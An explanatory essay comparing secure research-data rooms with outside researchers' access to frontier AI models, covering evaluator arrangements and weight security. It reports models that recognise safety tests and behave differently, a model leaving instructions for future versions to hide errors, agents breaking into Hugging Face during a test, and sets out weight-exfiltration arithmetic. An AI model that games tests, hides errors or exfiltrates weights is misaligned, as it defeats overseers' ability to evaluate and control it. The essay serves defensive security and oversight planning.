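IAB is the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. Its research data centre in Nuremberg holds confidential records on workers, households and employers. Until October 2011, researchers who needed to work directly with these records had to travel there. The centre then began letting researchers connect from partner institutions, most of which ran their own research data centres. It called the project "Research-Data-Centre in Research-Data-Centre", or RDC-in-RDC.

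A partner that already has a locked room and staff who supervise visitors needs little more than one of IAB's thin clients. The records stay in Nuremberg. *Technical and organisational measures for remote access to the micro data* (Heining and Bender, 2012) lists only two jobs for the partner, establishing the connection and controlling who gets in.

Jonas, a hypothetical economist in Dresden, wants to study whether apprenticeships protect people from unemployment. He applies to IAB, which can take up to a month to check a request, according to its *On-site Use and Remote Data Access*. His university then signs a contract with IAB. A separate contract between IAB and the host of the guest room sets out what the host must do, so the host never has to judge Jonas's project and IAB doesn't need a new agreement with the host for each applicant.

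Heining and Bender describe the procedure for a visit. It dates from 2012, so details may have changed.

1. IAB sends the host a list of people with valid contracts.
2. Jonas makes an appointment. When he arrives, the host's staff check his passport or identity card against the list.
3. IAB gives him his username and password by telephone, but only after the staff have confirmed who he is.
4. A supervisor enters a second password to open the connection to Nuremberg. Jonas doesn't know this password, and the supervisor doesn't know his.
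5. While he works, the staff make sure that he copies nothing from the screen by hand and doesn't use a phone or camera.
6. IAB's staff in Nuremberg check his results before he receives them.

Opening a session takes both passwords, so Jonas can't start work while the supervisor is out, and the supervisor can't look at the data after he has gone home. If the thin client sits idle, the connection closes and the supervisor has to enter her password again. Ruth could lend a colleague her SafePod card and password, but if Jonas lent out his password, his colleague would still have to get past the supervisor.

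IAB's early arrangements abroad relied less on the host. Its first American site, at the University of Michigan, had an IAB employee on site. For the next two, at Cornell and Berkeley, IAB planned to train the universities' staff to run the sites, have them swear to observe German data protection law, and send its own employees to inspect regularly. This cheaper arrangement seems to have become the norm, since IAB now offers advice from its staff only in Nuremberg.

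Delegation also made it easier to add sites. IAB's *Contact details for FDZ locations* lists 22 guest sites besides Nuremberg, including statistical offices, universities and two branches of Spain's central bank. The 13 in the European Union offer fuller data than those in Britain and North America, which offer only a version with extra anonymisation.

Murray (2022), in a presentation on access to sensitive data, reported that 69% of the German research data centres surveyed had guest workstations at their main location, but only 31% had them elsewhere. In an earlier survey, 58% of people who used such workstations in 2017 had travel costs.

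IAB is also developing access from researchers' offices, which may come to compete with its guest rooms as it does with SafePods. For now, IAB limits office access to German institutions and a few datasets, and masks the most sensitive variables. Researchers can also send IAB a program to run and receive the checked results without seeing the records. Jonas still needs the guest room to look through the unmasked records while he works.

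### Sharing rooms between data services

Under RDC-in-RDC, a host opens its room to another organisation's data. In the International Data Access Network, five research data centres in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK aim to do this for one another. According to IAB's *International Data Access Network (IDAN)*, a researcher at any of the five would be able to reach the partners' data, with all the access points in one place.

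If each of the five centres accepted the other four, there would be 20 pairings of a data service with a partner's room. A researcher in Paris comparing French and German wages could work on both countries' records without travelling to Nuremberg. IAB currently has sites at CASD's building in Malakoff and the UK Data Archive in Colchester but none in the Netherlands, so the network looks incomplete for IAB's own data.

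The partners recognise one another's rooms and supervision, but IAB, at least, does not recognise the others' project approvals. It requires its own application and contract wherever the researcher works. The Paris researcher would spend less on train fares but still need permission from each country.

Germany is trying a similar arrangement domestically with RDCnet, in which German centres agree to open their guest workstations to one another's data. The network is described in *Secure data access point network* by KonsortSWD, a consortium that builds shared infrastructure for social science data. KonsortSWD has also had a working group on certifying guest workstations. A common certificate would serve the same purpose for these rooms as the standard design does for SafePods, but it would be harder to maintain because the rooms and their staff differ.

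### What a person on site adds to a booth

| | SafePod coordinator | American administrator | Supervisor at an IAB guest site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Host | Census Bureau, at the host's expense | Host |
| Presence during a session | Outside the booth or elsewhere in the building | Part of the week | Required throughout, under the 2012 rules |
| Part in the login | None | Arranges the account | Enters a second password |
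| Advice on the research | No | Yes | No |

The German supervisor is in the best position to stop a breach as it happens. If a researcher takes out a phone, she can intervene before he photographs anything, whereas a reviewer might not see the SafePod footage until the following week. But she can intervene only if she is watching. Heining and Bender require her to be present, not necessarily to sit behind the researcher, and few people could watch someone else run regressions for six hours. IAB doesn't appear to publish a count of the breaches its supervisors catch, so their effectiveness can't be compared with that of the SafePod cameras.

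The American administrator is more useful for preventing honest mistakes. If Dana wants to add a dataset that her approval doesn't cover, or is about to take a page of unchecked results home, she can ask someone who knows the rules and works for the organisation that wrote them. Ruth's coordinator can't answer such questions, so Ruth would have to telephone ONS. Since most problems in Desai and colleagues' experience were honest mistakes, this help may do as much for security as surveillance does. But the administrator is of little use against a thief, who could come back when the administrator has gone home.

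A dedicated member of staff makes financial sense only in a busy room. A half-time student administrator for a room with nine thin clients costs about $4,900 a year per seat. The average SafePod had about 61 bookings in 2023, so the same post would add more than $700 to the cost of each one. The network therefore uses library staff who have other work to do.

Low use is therefore a serious problem for an American centre. A centre with a full-time administrator would need nine to twelve outside researchers paying the usual fees to cover its payment to the Bureau, before rent. It can replace the administrator with a student or ask its consortium to pay more, and a branch can also share an administrator with a neighbour. Two centres had closed by 2019, each about eight years after it opened: Carnegie Mellon's in 2004 and RTI International's in 2018. Nagaraj and Tranchero don't give the reasons,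 so we can't tell whether low use was the cause.

A German host can respond to low demand by opening less often. The Dresden site lists regular hours on two days a week, with others by arrangement, and Harvard's opens on three. Because the supervisors usually have other duties, the host loses little in a quiet month. Even so, Bremen and Düsseldorf, which were among the first sites in 2011, are not on IAB's current list, while Cologne and Hannover have joined it.

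## How outside researchers reach frontier models today

Amina, a hypothetical computer scientist at the University of Exeter, suspects that a frontier model behaves well in safety tests only because it recognises them as tests. Ruth, Claire, Dana and Jonas each applied to a public body with a written procedure for outsiders, but Amina has to ask a company, which can refuse without giving a reason. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders get access to frontier systems at the developer's discretion, and often they can only send prompts and read replies.

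Some outsiders get more access than that. The table is ordered roughly from least to most access, although someone working on company premises may see many internal documents but less of the model itself than they would through a remote white-box service.

| Route | What it allows | Who gets it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Prompts and replies, and sometimes fine-tuning | Customers |
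| Researcher programme | Much the same, at lower cost | Applicants the developer accepts |
| Testing before release | Prompts to unreleased versions, or to versions without safeguards | Government institutes, specialist evaluators, some hired participants |
| Remote white-box service | Recording and changing the model's internal numbers | Mainly people studying open models |
| Work on company premises | Internal records, staff and unreleased models, within agreed limits | A few evaluators the developer chooses |
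| Copy of the weights | Almost any experiment | Anyone, if the developer has published the weights |

### What each kind of study needs

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, a researcher sends prompts and reads the replies, which may include the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and lets the researcher fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). With white-box access, the researcher can also change the model's internal numbers while it runs and choose the formula that guides the fine-tuning.

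Capability tests mostly need prompts and outputs. To find out whether a model can break into a computer, a tester gives it a practice computer and watches what happens. The results also depend on the test software. OpenAI writes in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many early evaluations treated models like chatbots. Newer ones give the model tools and let it work through a long task, so a poor score may reflect a badly built test. The model's chain of thought can help the tester tell whether it couldn't do the task or refused to.

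Grey-box access makes some of these tests more precise. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, Amina could ask 1,000 times and still have a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). If the developer shows her the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, she can calculate the answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words. A two-word answer with probabilities of 0.1 and then 0.01 has a probability of 0.001. This works only for answers she can write down in advance, and a dangerous answer may have thousands of wordings.

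Amina's own question needs interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. She could go about it in four steps:

1. She runs the model on several hundred prompts that are obviously tests and several hundred from ordinary use.
2. She records the activations, the intermediate numbers behind each reply.
3. She trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone, and checks it on new prompts.
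4. She alters the activations so that a test prompt looks like ordinary use to the classifier, and sees whether the model behaves worse.

The last step matters because the classifier might have picked up something irrelevant, such as the length of the prompts. Researchers can view or change activations without having a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues classify a limited view of activations as grey-box access and the ability to change them as white-box access.

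The same is true of fine-tuning. She can upload examples, let the developer's computers adjust the weights, and then question the altered model. Charnock and colleagues note that customers could already fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud service. Evaluators use fine-tuning to bring out harmful abilities that a model's usual training conceals, which gives them a better estimate of the worst it could do.

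Researchers were arguing about these needs before the current evaluator programmes began. In 2023, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager studied the access that outside researchers require. Charnock and colleagues cite them among the proponents of "structured access", in which a researcher works on the model through an interface the developer controls. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued for deeper access than this. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that contributed to the paper, says in its summary that an evaluator should establish why a model behaves as it does as well as how. Charnock and colleagues also cite the paper for evidence that black-box methods are unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

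*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access is easy to repeat, works on any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That claim looks weaker now, because Apollo Research warns in *All Governances Papers* that a model capable of deception could recognise an evaluation, behave safely during it and act differently once in use. If Amina's suspicion is right, more prompts of the same kind would only produce more good behaviour.

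### Public access and testing before release

Anyone can study a public model by paying to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also run programmes that give selected researchers free credits. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reports in *Featured Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers charge for use. Free credits let researchers run more tests, but don't give them access to the model's activations. The public version also has safeguards that can hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits may prevent researchers from running enough trials.

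Evaluators with a closer relationship to the developer can start before a model's release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies' safety practices, that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model (versions saved during training) as well as the launch candidates. It named METR, Apollo Research, a company called Pattern Labs, and the government institutes now called the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the two institutes, so their access depends on the company's consent, as METR's does.

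For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its test software and answered some of METR's questions about risk. METR accessed the models only through an API, which lets one program send requests to another over the internet. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary.

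People with no special standing in AI research have also used a model without safeguards. Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that the participants came from two contracting firms and that Deloitte graded the plans. The participants were subjects in Anthropic's experiment and couldn't have used the model to study their own questions.

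API access resembles Ruth's login from her office. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer relies on the evaluator's employer to control who sees the results. METR (2026) sorts the information it receives into six levels of confidentiality, and only a small internal group can see information at the strictest level. METR also disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in 2026. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but the theft of a key for a railfree model would have been more serious.

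Some evaluations also rely more on documents than on the model. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. This let METR check Anthropic's reasoning about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which nobody could do by questioning the model.

### What the EU code asks of developers

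Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Charnock and colleagues report that signatories must give external evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information about them and enough time. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and the code doesn't specify what a developer must provide in each case.

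Charnock and colleagues propose an answer:

| Their reading of "appropriate" | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| State of the art | Grey-box | Substantial | A large gain in capability |
| More innovative | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release decision that depends on the result |

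The table is their interpretation of the code, so a developer could sign the code and offer less than the table describes. At the table's lowest level, Amina would get no activations.

The code is more specific about time. According to Charnock and colleagues, it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. By contrast, they report that external evaluators, including Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had a week or less to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, a team can run tests it has already built, but it has little time to fix a test that fails or design a new one. A longer period can delay a release, and the developer may change the model while evaluators are still examining an old version.

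### White-box access through a remote service

The National Deep Inference Fabric, run from Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, offers remote white-box access to open models, whose developers have published the weights. A researcher writes a short program on their own computer that lists the activations they want to record or change. The service runs the program on a large model already loaded on its machines and sends back the requested values. Several researchers can run separate programs on the same loaded model.

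The service exists mainly because large models need expensive hardware. One published version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, so holding them in memory takes at least 11 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Amina's department may not have that many available. Anyone can download the weights, so the service doesn't have to stop her from copying them.

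A developer could use the same design for a secret model, and Charnock and colleagues argue that an API can offer some grey-box and white-box tools. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines how to secure such remote evaluations. Secret models are harder to protect than open ones because a researcher may be able to work out parts of the model from the measurements she receives, a risk that the host of an open model can ignore.

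In January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* described outsiders' access to the internals of frontier models as "highly limited". Amina could sensibly start by testing her four-step method on an open model. But a closed model with different training might recognise tests more often or differently, so her result wouldn't settle her original question.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September

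An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access the public doesn't have. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. A dangerous model could do harm inside the company before release, and much of the risk depends on how the company monitors its models, which a tester can't see through an API. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but a recent incident supports its argument. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo points out that the problem arose well before the final version of the model existed.

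The investigation of that attack also showed the limits of a short visit. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit initially spent two days at OpenAI, and later visits brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

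In September Anthropic promised to bring in evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. They would be able to watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted evaluators to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their editorial independence a few days later.

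The companies' terms were less generous at first. On 5 October, both were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in a Reuters account in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to a rival. One idea was for company employees to watch the evaluators work, which would be closer supervision than Ruth has in a SafePod. Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports.

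### What has happened since

Anthropic moved first. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on these terms.
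- The second tier brings more information and the right to publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions.
- METR is in the third tier, which adds employee-like access.

Anthropic had earlier named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic funds that work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR avoids the problem by refusing payment for its evaluations.

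OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse models' internal workings during training.

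The published terms are detailed enough to compare three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, much as risk staff have | Selected models and checkpoints, training records, code, approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for security, technical or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides on each request for more |
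| Publication | No veto over findings; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and provides the devices they use. The unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused.

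Apollo may also talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. It can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told an Apollo researcher that a monitor had been off for a week, the researcher would need to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal, but readers might not learn what the engineer had said.

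Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she also said that staff help outsiders find problems they hadn't thought to look for. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

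Mother Jones questioned whether the assessments are independent, since OpenAI controls so much of what the assessors see. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of this criticism. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. One of his objections is that none of the four partners will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

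That judgement seems right for OpenAI. Anthropic has come closer to its promise with METR, though its other evaluators have less access. Both companies have allowed longer and more thorough work than was usual a year earlier. METR's records show that one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They also show that a similar exercise of the same length at OpenAI, joined by a researcher from Redwood Research, found new weaknesses there, and Transluce will have six weeks for its work.

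### Employee-level access and white-box access

An evaluator with an employee's badge may still be unable to do Amina's experiment. METR's staff at Anthropic can read internal records, but not information about the model's architecture. Researchers usually need to know something about how a model's layers are arranged to record its activations, so this restriction could rule out a good deal of interpretability work.

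At OpenAI, METR can sample from checkpoints, which means sending them prompts and reading the responses. Apollo can do the same with versions from the middle of training, which is valuable for its research because problems can emerge during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions telling future versions to hide errors from users. An evaluator with access to the training records could look for when this started. This arrangement still provides mostly black-box access to the model, combined with unusually good access to the records around it.

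Goodfire is the exception and has the clearest white-box role of the assessors, because its researchers will study model internals directly. It will publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the findings. Goodfire's work therefore resembles a service to the developer more than the other assessors' work does.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a longer list of what OpenAI may share with assessors, including source code, training data and model checkpoints. A checkpoint contains a full set of weights, but sharing one could mean letting assessors use it on OpenAI's machines without letting them take it away. The terms that Apollo, METR and Transluce describe don't include taking a copy.

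### A copy of the weights

Researchers can download the weights of open models and do nearly anything with them, including every step of Amina's experiment. Apart from the need for hardware, the main limitation is that they can't study closed models this way.

A copy would also protect the evaluator from the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also have secrets, such as unpublished test questions. If Amina sends her questions through a company's API, the company may be able to read them and train its next model to answer them well. With her own copy, she could keep the questions private. She could also repeat the experiment in three years, even if the developer had withdrawn the model by then.

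Developers could meet some of these needs without handing over the weights, for instance by promising to keep old versions available and not to look at an evaluator's prompts. Amina would have to trust them to keep the second promise, because she couldn't inspect their servers.

In all these arrangements, outsiders reach closed models over the internet or on the developer's premises. None involves an accredited access point at a university. A developer may have an unannounced agreement with a university, but Amina couldn't apply to use it. She could apply to study LEO in Exeter's SafePod, but to study a closed model she would have to join an organisation that already has access or persuade the developer to make an exception.

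## What an accredited booth would protect if the asset were a model

Suppose an AI developer agrees to let Amina run her experiment from Exeter's SafePod. The model stays on the developer's servers, as LEO stays with ONS, and the booth's computer shows her a session on the developer's system.

The precautions are the same as Ruth's, but the asset is very different. One row of the Longitudinal Education Outcomes (LEO) dataset can reveal a neighbour's pay. A thief would have to copy a huge file to steal a model, because one weight out of a trillion reveals nothing useful. Unlike a table of earnings, a model can also act by itself.

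| Threat | What the SafePod does about it | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the weights over the network | Very little | Limits on what the server can send |
| A passer-by reads the screen | Walls, a door and a monitor that switches off | Little else |
| Amina photographs a secret | The locker and camera deter her, and a reviewer may notice days later | To keep the secret off her screen |
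| Someone uses Amina's stolen password | The coordinator checks faces and passports | To refuse logins from anywhere else |
| Malicious software on Amina's laptop hijacks the session | She uses the booth's computer instead | Regular checks of that computer |
| The model attacks other systems | Nothing | A sealed test environment |

### Why the weights should stay out of the booth

Lightfoot's fallback of keeping an encrypted computer or drive in the booth would remove the main protection for a model before the session began, because a burglar could steal the whole file.

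It would also fall short of fairly basic security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes five security levels, each meant to stop stronger attackers than the last. From level 2, weights are kept on servers, never on local devices. From level 3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new copy, and no more than 20 people can make one.

The model wouldn't run in the booth. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes, so they need at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If each processor drew 700 watts, together they would draw about 9 kilowatts, roughly three times what a British wall socket can supply. Nearly all of that would turn into heat, about as much as four or five fan heaters produce, and the booth can already get too hot in summer.

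RAND thinks a room where people work directly on the weights is promising for the most flexible research, but expensive and hard to scale. The room's computers have no outside network connection or working USB ports, and guards or scanners stop people from carrying electronic devices in or out. Engineers can run any code they like, because they can leave only with what they remember or write on paper. The room would have to be near the developer's hardware, so it would be a safe room rather than a booth in a library.

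### Copying a terabyte

Developers of closed models rarely publish how many weights, or parameters, their models have. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has about 1.05 trillion, so a trillion is a reasonable round number. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up a terabyte.

If the weights somehow appeared on Amina's monitor and she had smuggled in a phone, she would need 400 million photographs to copy the model. Hexadecimal uses two characters for each byte, so a screen of 5,000 characters would show 2,500 bytes. At one photograph a second, eight hours a day, every day, copying the model would take about 38 years.

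A one-gigabit network link carries 125 million bytes a second, so it could move the same file in about 2.2 hours. Cameras and walls do little to prevent the theft of weights, because the SafePod's footage of those hours would show a researcher sitting at a desk.

A thief may not need the whole file. RAND points out that models still work fairly well with only four bits per weight. Many models also consist of partly separate sections, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the file, which would be 100 gigabytes for the terabyte model. Amina would still need almost four years to photograph that much, but the link could carry it in 13 minutes.

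Photographing digits is also a clumsy method. If Amina could run her own program on the server, it could draw dense patterns like QR codes for her phone to film. At 100,000 bytes per pattern and ten patterns a second, she could copy a terabyte in about 35 eight-hour days. The SafePod's camera would help, since a reviewer would have weeks to notice a phone pointing at a flickering screen. But it is safer to prevent the program from sending out so much data.

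In distillation, an attacker collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. The size of the weights file doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need the weights. RAND recommends limiting how many requests each login can make and blocking patterns of questions that look like distillation. Both measures should run on the server, because a coordinator outside the booth can't see what Amina is asking.

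### Limits on the server and the link

RAND suggests two ways to let people work with the weights remotely at level 3. One is to allow only functions that security staff have checked. Checking them is hard because even a function that returns a single weight could expose the whole model if a program called it a trillion times. RAND also warns that an engineer who can choose any formula for scoring the model, and see the score, can easily work out the weights. White-box access in Charnock and colleagues' sense includes that choice, so a developer would have to restrict it carefully. Popular interpretability software fails RAND's test because it gives the user full access to the weights.

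The other way is to let researchers run any code but limit how fast data can leave the server. RAND's example is a cap of 400 kilobytes an hour, about nine times as much as a person can read in that time. At that rate, copying out a terabyte would take 285 years.

Amina could work under this cap if she planned for it. Suppose she uses 1,000 prompts, and each layer of the model produces 10,000 two-byte activations per prompt. One layer's activations would total 20 megabytes and take 50 hours to send, and 100 layers would take 5,000 hours. But if she trained her classifier on the developer's server and took away only the finished classifier for one layer, the file would be about 20 kilobytes and take three minutes to send. Ruth already works this way with LEO.

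RAND also mentions a looser allowance of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 people on the list. One person would need 83 years to take a terabyte, but the number of people matters as much as the limit on each one. If all 50 conspired, or if one attacker stole all their logins, taking a terabyte would need only 20 months, and taking the 100-gigabyte version would need two.

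A normal SafePod session would break the 400-kilobyte cap almost immediately, because the data service sends pictures of a desktop. Even a modest video stream of two megabits a second uses 900 megabytes an hour, more than 2,000 times the cap. The developer could solve this by running Amina's desktop on a separate computer and limiting the connection between that computer and the one that holds the weights. The pictures could then show only what had already passed through the limited connection.

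The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, has drafted a standard for the highest security level that uses a similar layout. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) puts the weights in sealed "Weight Enclaves" inside a larger protected network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave, so the limit should hold even if attackers get past the other defences undetected.

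The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and hardly affected legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Whether a limit makes sense depends partly on who is using the model. A public chatbot that sent 500 million replies a day at 2,000 bytes each would send out a terabyte every day, as much data as the weights themselves. A strict cap would shut down the service. Amina needs only a few kilobytes of results, so the case for a cap is much stronger for a research booth.

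### Secrets that fit in one photograph

The 2,500 bytes in one of Amina's photographs are a tiny fraction of the weights, but they can hold about 400 words of English. That is enough to describe an important part of a model's design or give someone dangerous instructions.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how that improve AI models. They report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival who stole a year's worth of these improvements could therefore get the same performance with about a third of the computing power. The improvements are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and someone can reveal one in a conversation or by leaving a screen visible.

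A SafePod has the same strengths and weaknesses in protecting small secrets as it does in protecting LEO. It keeps passers-by from reading the screen, but if Amina hides a phone in her coat, one photograph may be enough to copy the secret.

Amina could also remember what she saw. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat casual conversations and conference talks as major risks that technical controls alone can't prevent. Their main remedy is to give each person only the information they need. The developer could tell Amina that she is recording "layer 40" without explaining how the layers connect or how it trained the model. But if she received 10,000 numbers for each prompt, she would still learn how wide the layer was. Hiding more from her would also make her results harder to interpret.

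Dangerous outputs need protection too. If Amina tests a version without safeguards, a single reply could contain instructions for making a weapon, even if the weights never leave the server. Reading it in a closed booth is better than reading it in a shared office. The developer would also need a new kind of output checking, because a rule that each table cell must represent at least ten people wouldn't catch dangerous chemistry.

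Unreleased results are another small secret. If Amina found that a forthcoming model was unusually good at breaking into banks, attackers would want to know before the banks had prepared. A booth could keep strangers from seeing her finding, but it couldn't stop her from repeating something that fits in a sentence.

### The approved person, alone, on a clean machine

A booth's clearest advantage is tying a login to a person and a place. An attacker can normally use a stolen API key from anywhere. If the developer accepted Amina's login only from approved booths, a thief with her password would also have to get past the coordinator.

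In the booth, Amina also uses a SafePod computer instead of her own. RAND describes a breach at LastPass, a password storage company, that started on an employee's personal computer. The attackers exploited a flaw in media software that its maker had fixed more than two years earlier, but the employee evidently hadn't installed the update. A SafePod computer doesn't need media software, and Amina can't reach the machine to install any.

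It is harder to be sure that she remains the person at the keyboard. A developer could add a fingerprint check like the SD-Box's and watch sessions live. Live monitoring would be impractical for every user of LEO, but perhaps not for a dozen researchers with access to a frontier model. These checks would not show whether she intended to steal anything.

### Which attackers a library booth could keep out

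RAND defines its five levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. The last column below is an estimate for a SafePod that gives researchers some direct access to the weights.

| Level | Attackers | A relevant requirement | Could a library SafePod meet the level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access logs and a second login factor | Yes |
| 2 | Skilled hackers making a moderate effort | Physical security keys for login | Probably, with some additions |
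| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Suppliers as secure as the developer | Only after a major upgrade |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | No third-party access to the weights | No |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works alone | No |

These levels apply to the whole system that protects the weights, so the booth's effect depends on what Amina can do from it. If she can send only a few kinds of approved request, the booth is like a customer's laptop. Someone who took it over could send the same requests but couldn't copy the weights, and the server could still be very secure. If she can run any code on the weights, so can anyone who takes over the booth, and the booth has to be as secure as the rest of the system.

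At level 3, a supplier whose staff or software could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the developer. This would apply to St Andrews, which configures the booth's computer, and probably to Exeter's coordinators. RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for employees with access to the weights or other sensitive systems, well beyond the basic check on SafePod coordinators.

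At level 4, the main problem would be that Amina is a third party, and RAND would bar third parties from the weights however good the room was. Outsiders could still use the model through specialised hardware that accepts simple requests for answers and, if necessary, for fine-tuning, but recording activations isn't among the requests RAND lists.

RAND expects at least some interpretability research at security level 5 to be done in person on a completely isolated network. It wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this level. The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

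Thiergart and colleagues allow remote offices, so an accredited access point could exist even at level 5, but it would be very different from a SafePod. Their draft draws on the American standard for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. The room would have shielding against radio signals, normally no windows, and an entrance with two interlocking doors to stop anyone slipping in behind an approved person. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times, whereas a SafePod has one person inside. The rules would also ban wireless devices, microphones and cameras, including the kind of camera a SafePod has.

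Even in that room, Amina couldn't code interactively. The draft prohibits it inside a Weight Enclave, so the developer would have to test and digitally sign each program before it could run there. Interpretability researchers often look at a result, change a line of code and try again. If approval took two days and she revised her program 30 times, she would spend 60 days waiting.

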